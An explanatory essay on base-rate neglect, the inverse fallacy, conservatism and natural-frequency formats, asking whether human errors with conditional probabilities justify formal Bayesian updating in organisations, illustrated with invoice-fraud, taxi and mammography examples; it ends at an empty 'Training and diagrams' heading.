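# Does human difficulty with conditional probabilities justify formal Bayesian updating in organisational decisions?

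## The question, Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is a theorem for calculating how probable a hypothesis is given a piece of evidence. This is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(A|B). Organisations routinely act on such probabilities, mostly without writing them down. An auditor wants to know how likely fraud is given a warning from the accounting software, and a factory manager wants to know how likely it is that a defective part came from one supplier rather than another.

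People often misjudge conditional probabilities, and business schools warn managers about it, as Baucells (2018) does in *Updating Probabilities*, a teaching note from the Darden School of Business. Some conclude that organisations should calculate these probabilities instead of trusting intuition. Edwards (1966), a psychologist working under contract to the US Air Force, argued for this in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, and thought the idea as relevant to medicine, law, government and business as to military command. Sceptics reply that organisations mostly use analysis to defend decisions they have already made on political or narrative grounds, so better arithmetic would change little.

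### A thousand invoices

A firm passes 1,000 invoices through an automated fraud screen. Ten of them are fraudulent. The screen flags 9 of those 10 and about 89 (9%) of the 990 honest invoices. Collins (2022) uses the same figures for a COVID-19 test in *Explaining base rate neglect*, which he wrote for the staff of an investment manager. How likely is a flagged invoice to be fraudulent?

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
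|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The probability that the clerk's flagged invoice is fraudulent is about 9%, because only 9 of the 98 flagged invoices are fraudulent. It is tempting to answer 90%, because the screen catches 90% of frauds. But honest invoices outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the honest ones is far more invoices than a large share of the fraudulent ones.

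The flag is still useful because it raises the chance of fraud from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 11. For an invoice that the screen does not flag, the chance falls to 1 in 902.

The *base rate* is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone knows anything specific about the case. In the table, it is 10 frauds in 1,000 invoices, or 1%. Thompson and Schumann (1987), writing about criminal trials, distinguish it from the incidence rate, the share of some population that has the telltale characteristic. Here that characteristic is the flag, which 98 in 1,000 invoices have. The relevant group is called the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a base rate comes, and somebody has to choose it. All invoices, invoices from new suppliers and invoices over $10,000 will generally have different fraud rates, and the same invoice may belong to all three groups.

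A *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The clerk's prior is 1% and the posterior is 9%. The prior equals the base rate here only because the clerk knows nothing else. A clerk who had heard a rumour about the supplier would reasonably start with a prior above 1%, though the base rate would still be 1%.

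Counts of cases from one group, such as "9 of the 98 flagged", are *natural frequencies*. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015) explain in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* that the usual percentages are normalised. The screen's 90% is a share of the frauds alone and its 9% is a share of the honest invoices alone, so neither figure reflects how many frauds there were. The counts 9 and 89 do reflect that number, so they give the answer directly, as 9 out of 98.

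### Two probabilities that look alike

P(flag | fraud) is 9 out of 10, and P(fraud | flag) is 9 out of 98. Both fractions count the same nine invoices, but the first divides by the number of fraudulent invoices and the second by the number of flagged ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example from real mortality figures. Of about 16.6 million Americans aged 75 or over at the start of 2000, some 1.36 million died during the year, so the probability of dying given that age was about 8%. Total deaths were about 2.4 million, so the probability that someone who died was in that age group was 57%.

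Mistaking P(evidence | hypothesis) for P(hypothesis | evidence) is the *inverse fallacy*. It makes a hypothesis about a rare event look much too probable, but in other cases it can make a hypothesis look too improbable. In an example from Hoffrage and colleagues, a manufacturer buys 30% of its materials from supplier A and the rest from supplier B. Defects affect 15% of A's materials and 10% of B's. Out of 1,000 items, 45 defective ones come from A and 70 from B, so the probability that a defective item came from A is 45/115, or 39%. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy will say 15%, which is even lower than the 30% they would have given before learning of the defect.

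### From the counts to the rule

To get Bayes' rule, take the invoice fraction apart. The 9 flagged frauds are the total number of invoices, times the share that is fraudulent, times the share of frauds that the screen flags:

9 = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9

The 89 false alarms come about in the same way from the honest invoices:

89 ≈ 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.09

Put the first number over the sum of the two. The 1,000 cancels, which is why the size of the firm makes no difference:

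P(fraud | flag) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.092

With H for any hypothesis and E for any evidence, this is the probability form of the rule:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)]

P(H) is the prior and P(H|E) is the posterior. Statisticians call P(E|H) and P(E|not H) *likelihoods*. For a test or screen, P(E|H) is the hit rate and P(E|not H) is the false-alarm rate.

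The other form uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. It is easier to do in one's head. Among all the invoices the odds of fraud are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Among the flagged ones they are 9 to 89. What takes us from the one to the other is the *likelihood ratio*, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.09, which is 10. So:

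posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

(1 to 99) × 10 = 10 to 99

Odds of 10 to 99 are a probability of 10/109, again about 9%. (The odds of 9 to 89 in the table differ very slightly, because 9% of 990 is 89.1.)

The odds form separates the strength of the evidence from the initial probability of the hypothesis, which people tend to confuse. Suppose the firm installs the same screen in an office where one invoice in ten is fraudulent. The likelihood ratio is still 10, but the prior odds are now 1 to 9, so a flagged invoice has a 53% chance of being fraudulent. If one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, the chance is about 1%. Weaker evidence can leave the probability low even when the base rate is higher. Collins asks his investors to imagine that 10% of fund managers are skilled, and that skilled managers have a 90% chance of beating the market while unskilled ones have a 40% chance.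 The likelihood ratio is then 2.25, and a manager who has beaten the market has a 20% chance of being skilled.

The same rule applies to a second piece of evidence, with the posterior from the first as the new prior. Suppose the supplier changed its bank details last week, and such changes are ten times as common with fraudulent invoices as with honest ones. Multiplying the earlier odds of 10 to 99 by ten gives 100 to 99, which is about even. The result is the same whichever fact is considered first.

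As Edwards discusses, one may multiply the ratios in this way only if, once we know whether the invoice is fraudulent, knowing one sign does not help us predict the other. If the screen flags invoices because the bank details have changed, the clerk is counting a single fact twice. Dependence can also make two facts stronger evidence together than apart. In Edwards's example, a murder suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left; neither fact is much evidence of guilt without the other. Somebody has to notice such connections, because the formula does not detect them.

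### Errors, and two standards for judging them

A judgement can depart from Bayes' rule in several ways. *Base-rate neglect* is giving the base rate less weight than the rule requires, as when a clerk says the flagged invoice is 60% likely to be fraudulent. *Conservatism* is revising a probability in the right direction but by less than the rule requires, as when a clerk goes from 1% to 3% on seeing the flag. The inverse fallacy would produce an answer of exactly 90%. In a case like this one, it amounts to ignoring the base rate altogether, and Goodwin, Önkal and Stekler (2018) note in *What if you are not Bayesian* that researchers have disputed whether it is distinct from base-rate neglect.

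All three are judged errors by the standard of Bayes' rule, and that judgment assumes more than arithmetic. The definition of conditional probability only relates probabilities held at a single time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that a further principle, conditionalization, is needed to say that a person who learns E ought to adopt the old P(H|E) as the new probability of H. The principle also requires that E be everything the person has learned, so a clerk who updates on the flag but ignores a phone call from the supplier's bank has not followed it.

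Following Bayes' rule does not guarantee an accurate answer. A person's probabilities are *coherent* if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. They are *accurate* to the extent that they are close to what happens, which researchers usually measure with a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a forecast more the further it lies from the outcome. A clerk who starts from a base rate of 50% and updates correctly will give the flagged invoice a probability of 91%, which is coherent but badly wrong for this firm.

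### Calculating, as opposed to thinking in probabilities

*Formal Bayesian updating* means writing down priors and likelihoods and calculating the posterior, instead of judging it directly. It is more specific than being comfortable with uncertainty, putting a percentage on a forecast, or changing one's mind when the facts change.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, assigns probability ranges to the words intelligence analysts use, so "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. Analysts must explain the basis for their uncertainty and should name developments that would change it. The directive does not require them to state a prior, estimate a likelihood ratio or multiply anything, so they can comply fully and still arrive at "likely" by unaided judgement. Evidence that these practices help therefore does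 not show that Bayesian calculation helps.

### The argument in four steps

The argument from human error to formal updating in organisations needs four claims, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. Unaided judgement of conditional probabilities errs in ways that matter.
2. Calculating from supplied inputs errs less.
3. People in the organisation can supply good enough inputs.
4. The result can change the decision.

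Laboratory experiments bear mainly on the first claim. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging people's answers. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom (1983), in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, distinguish using the rule to prescribe how people should evaluate hypotheses from using it to describe how they actually do. The argument for organisations adds a third use, as an office procedure, and a rule that is a good standard may still work poorly as a procedure. The second claim is therefore necessary, and testing it requires comparing calculated with unaided judgement on the same material. Theoretical arguments are also relevant here, since they are meant to show why the calculated answer should count as the right one.

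On the third claim, the invoice example makes the method look better than it is, because the example supplies the inputs. Firms can collect some of these inputs themselves. Internal Auditor's *Teaching an algorithm to filter false flags* describes a company where staff spent half an hour a week reviewing the previous week's alerts and counting the genuine issues, the false alarms and the issues the system had missed. Even with such data, the term "false positive rate" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of honest cases that the system flags, which is 9% in the invoice example, or the share of flagged cases that turn out to be honest, which is 91%. The base rate is harder to measure, since a fraud that nobody discovers is recorded as an honest invoice.

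Where no records exist, someone must estimate the inputs. Edwards proposed that experts judge the likelihood ratios and a computer combine them. He assumed that experts could learn to do this well enough, but acknowledged that it was a lot of work, since five hypotheses and 100 items of data call for 400 ratios. He worried less about the prior, because a military warning system would receive so many reports that they would soon outweigh almost any starting figure. A clerk with a single flag has only one piece of evidence, so an error in the base rate directly affects the answer. Case reports from organisations that have tried the method are the most direct evidence on whether people can supply the inputs. The third claim also faces an objection of principle from *radical uncertainty*, in which nobody can list the possible outcomes well enough to give them probabilities. The economist John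 Kay grants in *Decision-making, John Kay's way* that calculation works for a puzzle like Sudoku, where the range of possibilities is known, but holds that problems in business and politics are seldom of that kind.

As for the fourth claim, a wrong probability does harm only if it leads to a wrong choice. According to Goodwin and colleagues, this requires the judged and calculated probabilities to fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the better option changes. Suppose that paying a fraudulent invoice costs the firm $5,000, and that a check costs $200 and always finds the fraud. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 4%. A clerk who believes it is 90% and a clerk who has calculated 9% will both check, so the tenfold error does no harm. If a check costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 20%, and the first clerk will check but the second will not. Checking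 all 98 flagged invoices would then cost $98,000 and prevent $45,000 in losses.

The reply about politics and narrative is also an objection to this last claim. Kay (2012), in *Beware of Franklin's Gambit in making decisions*, uses the term "Franklin's Gambit", after Benjamin Franklin, for the habit of finding reasons for what one already means to do. He had built economic models for companies, and came to think that managers valued them for justifying "decisions that had already been made on other grounds". Scholars of organisations use the term *symbolic use of analysis* for commissioning or showing analysis to signal competence or justify a choice rather than to make it. Studies of how organisations use analysis can help show how common this is, as can randomised trials, though a trial that measures only the accuracy of forecasts doesn't show whether anyone acted on them. The objection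 does not affect the other three claims. The clerk may misjudge the flag, the formula may correct the mistake and the firm's records may be excellent, but if the finance director has already decided to keep the supplier happy, the firm will pay the invoice whether the figure is 9% or 90%.

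## Laboratory evidence that people misjudge conditional probabilities

Psychologists have studied unaided judgement of conditional probabilities since the 1960s, mostly by giving people the inputs to Bayes' rule and comparing their answers with the rule's. People made opposite errors in two types of experiment. They gave too little weight to the base rate in stories about taxis, students and patients, and too little weight to new evidence when they watched chips being drawn from a bag.

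### The cab problem

A city has two taxi companies. Blue runs 85% of the cabs and Green runs 15%. One night a cab hits someone and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The posterior odds are therefore 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. Counting cabs gives the same answer. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones and 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green, so 12 of the 29 cabs he called Green would be Green.

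*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports a median answer of 80% to this problem, with 36% of participants giving exactly that figure. Only about a tenth gave answers close to 41%. Most participants were taking the entrance exams of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, so they had good reason to try. In earlier experiments, researchers had varied the order of the facts, the sizes of the companies and the reliability of the witness, and the typical answer still matched the witness's stated reliability.

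The witness said "Green", and he is right 41% of the time when he says that. He is right 96% of the time when he says "Blue", because nearly all the cabs are Blue. His 80% accuracy is an average over both kinds of report, and the tempting answer of 80% mistakenly applies that average to a "Green" report.

To test whether people leave out the base rate because they cannot combine two uncertain facts, Bar-Hillel added a second witness, 70% reliable, who said the cab was Blue. About half of the 27 people who saw this version answered 55%, midway between the 80% that one witness implied and the 30% that the other did. The correct answer is 23% if the witnesses' mistakes are independent. So people did combine the two testimonies, by averaging them, but they still left out the base rate. She concluded that they leave it out because it seems irrelevant to them. Other experiments she describes support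 this. Lyon and Slovic showed people written arguments for using the base rate, the witness or both, and half of them chose the argument that only the witness mattered. Hammerton gave people a similar problem without a base rate, and they did not notice that anything was missing.

If people neglect base rates because they seem irrelevant, they should give more weight to one that looks relevant. Bar-Hillel tested this with a story about a pumping station where one of two motors had caused 85% of past breakdowns, but an 80% reliable device now indicated that the other was at fault. The arithmetic is the same as in the cab problem, and the median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. That was partly luck, since the medians for five such stories with identical numbers ranged from 38% to 75%. A later test in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) went against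 her explanation. It compared the usual cab story with one that gave each company's share of hit-and-run drivers instead of its share of cabs, and found no real difference.

### Tom W., lawyers and engineers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky used a personality sketch of a graduate student called Tom W. One group of people ranked nine fields of study by how well he fitted each. Another group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them, and a third estimated each field's share of all graduate students. The ranking by likelihood followed the ranking by fit almost exactly. Computer science came top of both, although the third group estimated that it had only 7% of students. The two fields with the largest estimated shares, humanities and education (20%) and social science (17%), came near the bottom of both. Kahneman and Tversky called this prediction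 by *representativeness*, which means ordering outcomes by how closely they match one's impression of the case.

The Tom W. study does not prove that the predictions were wrong. Given the estimated shares, computer science should rank above humanities if the sketch is more than about three times as probable for a computer science student as for a humanities student, and a good sketch might be. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment that avoids this difficulty. The experimenters told one group that some sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The prior odds that a sketch describes an engineer are therefore 7 to 3 for the first group and 3 to 7 for the second. However informative the sketch is, the first group's posterior odds should be (7/3)², or 5.44, times the second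 group's. But the two groups gave practically the same probabilities.

### Physicians and test results

Trained people can also misjudge conditional probabilities in problems from their own work. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Even if the test detects every case, 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was 95%. Those 27 committed the inverse fallacy by taking the 5% chance that a healthy person tests positive for the chance that a person who tests positive is healthy.

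Eddy's 1982 mammography problem gives all the figures needed to calculate the probability that a woman with a positive test has breast cancer. Of the 40-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 7.8%, but most of the physicians Eddy asked said 70 to 80%.

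Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, uses this case to separate two errors that both give 80% in the cab problem, where the witness is equally reliable with either colour. A physician who ignored only the base rate, treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, would get 0.80/(0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. A physician who committed the inverse fallacy would say 80%, which is closer to the physicians' actual answers. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy leaves out the false-alarm rate as well as the base rate, so reminding them of the base rate may not be enough.

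### Chips from a bag

Edwards, who wanted experts to judge likelihood ratios and a computer to combine them, also ran experiments in which people combined the evidence themselves. A typical one uses two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

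Each red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable if the bag is the mostly red one, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each blue chip divides them by the same number. Four of the reds cancel the four blues, which leaves

(7/3)⁴ ≈ 30

The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are about 30 to 1 and the probability is 97%. People usually give a figure well below this, partly because eight reds out of 12 doesn't look like strong evidence. Only the surplus of reds over blues matters, so four reds in a row would also give 97%.

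This tendency is called conservatism, and the idea dominated the field for a time. Bar-Hillel recounts that many researchers said people essentially follow Bayes' rule but revise too cautiously. She dismissed conservatism as an artefact of the bag experiments, since an experimenter can choose numbers that make people revise too little or too much. Later experiments suggest that her dismissal was too sweeping.

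### One formula for both errors

Base-rate neglect and conservatism fit into one equation if we add two exponents to the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, credits this form to a 1980 paper by Grether. With a and b both equal to 1 it is Bayes' rule. If a is below 1, the person gives the base rate too little weight. If b is below 1, the evidence gets too little. For the cab problem, with b at 1:

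| a | Prior odds after weighting | Posterior odds | Probability that the cab was Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 63% |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 80% |

For the two bags of chips, the prior odds are 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so only b, the weight on the evidence, affects the answer. Kopp cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which people watched balls come out of an urn one at a time. The estimated weights were 0.90 to 0.95 on the prior and only 0.33 to 0.47 on the evidence. Applied once to the whole sample of eight reds and four blues, those values of b give answers between 75% and 83%.

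An experimenter cannot estimate both exponents from one answer to one problem. Someone who says 63% about the cab may have given the base rate half its proper weight (a = 0.5, b = 1), or may have weighted it correctly and trusted the witness too much (a = 1, b = 1.63). The experimenter has to vary the problem to tell these apart.

Kopp did this with data that he had collected in 1988 from 48 people at the University of Konstanz. Each of them solved urn problems and cab problems with the same arithmetic, some with a single ball or witness and some with three that agreed. The base rate averaged 15% and the reliability of each ball or witness 77.5%. These are the average answers for problems stated as probabilities:

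| Evidence | Correct answer | Urn problem | Cab problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball or witness | 38% | 38% | 60% |
| Three that agree | 88% | 36% | 72% |

The same people made both errors, depending on the story. In the urn problem, they hardly changed their answers when shown two more balls. In the cab problem, they gave one witness too much weight and three witnesses too little. The 38% for a single ball looks correct but is misleading, because about a third of people had just repeated the base rate and a quarter had repeated the reliability figure. Roughly correct answers came from 29% of people in that problem and from one person (2%) in the single-witness cab problem.

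Kopp suggests that people divide limited attention between the base rate and the evidence, and that the setting determines which gets more. An urn looks like a game of chance, which draws attention to the base rate, whereas a witness draws attention to the testimony. Kopp acknowledges that he devised this explanation after seeing the results and has not tested it against rival models. The finding that context matters does not depend on his explanation.

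### Whose prior, and which people?

All these calculations treat the stated base rate as the person's prior, but Mandel objects that the two can differ. Like the clerk who had heard a rumour about the supplier, a 40-year-old woman with several risk factors for breast cancer would be wrong to start from 1%. The standard problems also don't ask people what they believed beforehand, so nobody can observe them revising a belief. Mandel adds that if people do ignore base rates, it is odd to assume that the base rate was their prior.

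The objection is a good one, but people would need strange priors to arrive at these answers. A person who weighs the witness correctly and says 80% must have started from an even chance that the cab was Green, and nothing in the story suggests that. A physician who says 75% after a positive mammogram must have thought that about 26% of the women at a routine screening had cancer. Mandel says he disputes only what researchers should call the established findings, not the findings themselves. He would call the task statistical inference and reserve "Bayesian reasoning" for experiments that follow beliefs over time.

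Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, answered the objection by measuring people's priors. They showed people a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and asked them to draw a histogram of how probable each proportion of red was. People then saw five chips, four of them red, and drew a new histogram. Most largely or completely disregarded the prior they had just drawn. They were also moderately conservative, as though they had seen fewer than five chips. The neglect might be excusable here, because the prior was only a guess about an unfamiliar bag. In two further experiments, people received explicit information about the prior and neglected it less, but most still neglected it to some extent.

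Another doubt concerns the choice of problems, because the classic examples nearly all combine a very low base rate with an accurate test, where ignoring the base rate causes the largest errors. Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a much wider range of problems and found that people still neglected base rates. They also found that people fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it.

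An average value of a can therefore fail to describe anyone in the group. If half the people in a room say 41% about the cab and half say 80%, their average is 61%, close to the 63% of someone who gives the base rate half its proper weight. A group divided like this needs a different remedy from one in which everyone underweights the base rate. An organisation with a divided staff might do well to find out who already uses base rates before giving everyone a formula.

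Shavit argues that people also neglect a second base rate, the frequency of the evidence. Suppose an auditor has seen one warning sign 24 times and another eight times, and each was followed by a fraud three times out of four. The auditor remembers 18 frauds with the first sign and six with the second, and may think the first is the better guide. Dividing each count by how often the sign occurred corrects for this. The two-exponent formula has no term for this mistake, because it compares two hypotheses given the same evidence, so the frequency of the evidence cancels out. Researchers who study how people learn that one event predicts another have long known that people overrate common cues. Shavit adds the theory that the two kinds of neglect have separate weights in a single equation. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would test whether they vary independently.

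### From test problems to professional work

The first step of the argument for formal updating is that unaided judgement errs in ways that matter. Mistakes about an imaginary taxi do not by themselves show this, because they have no practical consequences. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that "we have been oversold on the base rate fallacy". He argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more when they have learned the rates from experience, when the problem uses frequencies, and when the base rate is more informative than the details of the case. He also argued that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, so a departure from the textbook answer may not be a mistake.

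People use base rates to some extent, but not enough to make their answers correct. Giving the base rate half its proper weight still yields 63% in the cab problem, when the cab was more probably Blue. Koehler's point about real base rates is harder to answer. Thomsen and Borgida (1996), in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, found his critique persuasive but defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Connolly (1996), in *Are base rates a natural category of information?*, thought that the base-rate fallacy might be undefined in natural settings, because facts there do not come labelled as "base rate" and "evidence". That seems right for a decision about a merger, but less convincing for a fraud screen or a medical test, where the two are fairly easy to tell apart.

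According to *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022), earlier studies had found that diagnosticians tend to discount known disease rates and relevant medical history, and others had linked base rate neglect to inaccurate judgements of job candidates and errors in legal decisions. But in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists who judged the output of software that marks suspicious areas on a scan did not ignore the base rate, since a statistical model predicted their answers significantly better when it included the base rate. The inverse fallacy did not fully explain their errors either.

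Neglecting base rates can also make predictions less accurate, which matters more to an organisation than departing from a formula. Bar-Hillel cites a 1955 study by Gage, who asked people to predict how strangers from a familiar population would fill in a questionnaire. Their predictions got worse after they had watched the strangers. Bar-Hillel suggests that vivid but weak impressions displaced what people already knew about the population, though Gage did not test this explanation.

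Software can also give people a false base rate. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 lay people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from symptoms that did little to distinguish the three. Each person judged 120 cases, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. One version of the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. Both gave correct advice half the time. Advice from the dengue-heavy version roughly doubled the odds that people would diagnose dengue instead of a cold, compared with advice from the balanced version. As the trials went on, people using the dengue-heavy version also diagnosed dengue more often before they saw the advice, so they seem to have absorbed its base rate.

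Von Felten and colleagues report that people at the outset showed little neglect of how much rarer dengue is than a cold, because they diagnosed dengue less often. That is a lenient test, since people still made about 63 diagnoses of dengue for every 100 of a cold, after reading that dengue was very rare and that Europe had reported six locally acquired cases. Bayes' rule would call for almost no diagnoses of dengue, because the symptoms barely distinguished the two diseases.

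The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of feedback. A clerk who has followed up 98 flagged invoices and found nine frauds already knows how likely a flagged invoice is to be fraudulent. As Bar-Hillel notes, anyone who knows from records how often cases with a sign have the condition no longer needs the base rate. People in the standard experiments had no such records. They worked alone on unfamiliar cases and usually did not find out what had happened. A 2007 experiment by Williams and Mandel, described by Mandel, was closer to working life because people saw 20 patients one after another before judging how likely an illness was. They still overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones, though 20 patients is very little experience for a doctor. The experiments support the first step for a person who has to judge a case from supplied figures. They do not show whether it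 holds for an audit team whose members discuss their cases and later learn which invoices were fraudulent.

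## Experiments on presenting the same numbers differently

The cab and mammography problems state their facts as percentages. If people get the right answer when they see the same facts as counts, a firm whose staff misread fraud alerts may only need to report the figures as counts. The staff's errors would not by themselves be a reason for formal updating.

### Why counts shorten the work

A clerk who knows only the three percentages for the fraud screen has five things to do:

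1. Subtract the base rate from 1 to get the honest share: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99
2. Multiply the base rate by the hit rate: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
3. Multiply the honest share by the false-alarm rate: 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891
4. Add the two products: 0.009 + 0.0891 = 0.0981
5. Divide the first product by the sum: 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

A clerk who reads that the screen flagged 9 fraudulent invoices and 89 honest ones needs only the last two steps, which are adding 9 and 89 to get 98 and dividing 9 by 98 to get about 9%. The first three steps bring in the base rate, which the counts already reflect.

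Counts don't simplify the calculation if they come from separate groups. "9 in every 10 frauds and 9 in every 100 honest invoices" uses whole numbers but leaves out how many frauds there are. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) found that 23% of people solved a medical problem correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with counts from separate groups.

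Someone still has to make the table. If the firm has records, that person only has to count. If it has only the software vendor's percentages, an analyst must do the multiplications, but only once for everyone who reads the report.

### How much counts help

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage began this line of research in 1995. Their participants solved 16% of problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as natural frequencies, according to Hoffrage and colleagues. In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, Cosmides and Tooby (1996) tested a frequency version of the disease problem that 11 of 60 doctors and students at Harvard had solved. Of their participants, 76% solved it, and 92% did in the best condition, where people first filled in squares on a grid to represent the patients. However, their version, as reprinted in *Comprehension and computation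 in Bayesian problem solving*, also made explicit that the test catches every case and that the people tested are a random sample, so clearer wording may account for some of the gain.

Later results are much less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, why, and for whom are natural frequency formats most effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, give the average success rates from the version published in 2017:

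| Format | Without a visual aid | With a visual aid |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 4% | 26% |
| Natural frequencies | 24% | 47% |

Adding a picture to the percentages helps about as much as replacing them with counts. Even with both improvements, about half of people fail.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's problems were mostly about medicine and everyday life. The closest evidence for business is a study in which Hoffrage and colleagues gave 440 executives and management students problems about suppliers, tax audits, sales and quality control. Correct answers rose from 20% with percentages to 39% with counts. Having heard of Bayes' rule beforehand made no difference. But the average answer was still off by 15 percentage points with counts, compared with 19 with percentages, so a firm that cares about the size of its errors would gain less than the near doubling of correct answers suggests.

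### Why many people still fail

People struggle with these problems partly because the text is hard to understand. Sirota and colleagues ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults, using medical problems from earlier research. With natural frequencies in the original wording, 1 to 4% of people answered correctly. The researchers then replaced phrases such as "12 of every 15 such women" with a full description of the women, and introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women". In most of the experiments, this raised the success rate to between 10 and 28%. When 849 of the participants got an arithmetic problem instead of a story, 87% solved it. Most people can evidently add and divide, but have trouble working out from the text which numbers to use.

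Some people also undo the help by turning counts back into probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write out their working. The students converted the counts in about half of the problems that gave them, and were then right only 9% of the time, compared with 61% when they kept the counts. Because the students chose their own method, the gap may partly reflect differences between the students who chose each one, though the stronger mathematicians were no more likely than the rest to use counts. Weber and colleagues attribute the conversions to habit, because German schools teach probability almost entirely with fractions and percentages.

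Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that presenting counts instead of probabilities mostly benefited people who were already good with numbers. They gave 346 college students an 11-question numeracy test and split them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group. With counts, the higher group solved a medical problem 27% of the time and a problem about drunk driving 31% of the time, compared with 7% and 10% for the lower group. With probabilities, hardly anyone in either group succeeded. A common mistake was to divide the right number of cases by the whole population, which in the invoice example gives 9 in 1,000 instead of 9 in 98. Chapman and Liu also describe an earlier study of prenatal screening in which counts helped obstetricians but not midwives or pregnant women.

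So the staff who most need help may get the least from a page of counts. A manager can easily avoid this problem by printing "9 of the last 98 flagged invoices were fraudulent" beside each alert. The experimenters leave out the total of 98 to see whether people can find it, but a firm has no reason to test its staff this way.

### Handling cases instead of reading about them

Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau, in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave people a pack of 20 cards with each problem. In one problem, each card represented a child. The front showed a television if the child watched too much television and a bicycle if not, and the back showed a child with or without glasses. People had to judge how likely a child with glasses was to watch too much television. Without any teaching, the cards raised the success rate across three such problems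 from 52% to 73% when the text used natural frequencies, and from 9% to 57% when it used probabilities.

The researchers credit the physical handling of the cards. Another possible explanation is that the pack supplied the counts missing from the text, since anyone could pick out the children with glasses and see how many had televisions on the other side. After a further experiment, the researchers concluded that a countable layout was not the whole explanation. Both explanations lead to much the same advice for an organisation, which is to have staff sort through real cases. A clerk might learn more from an hour spent dividing last quarter's flagged invoices into honest and fraudulent piles than from a lecture on false-alarm rates, though nobody has tested this on clerks.

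People can also learn these probabilities from experience. Sirota and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged the probability of a disease well after seeing representative cases one after another, although people do badly when they read a summary of such information. But the people who saw 20 patients in Williams and Mandel's experiment still misjudged low and high probabilities. Experience also misleads people when the cases are a biased selection. A clerk who hears back only about the flagged invoices that proved fraudulent will come to think the screen is nearly always right.

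### Training and diagrams

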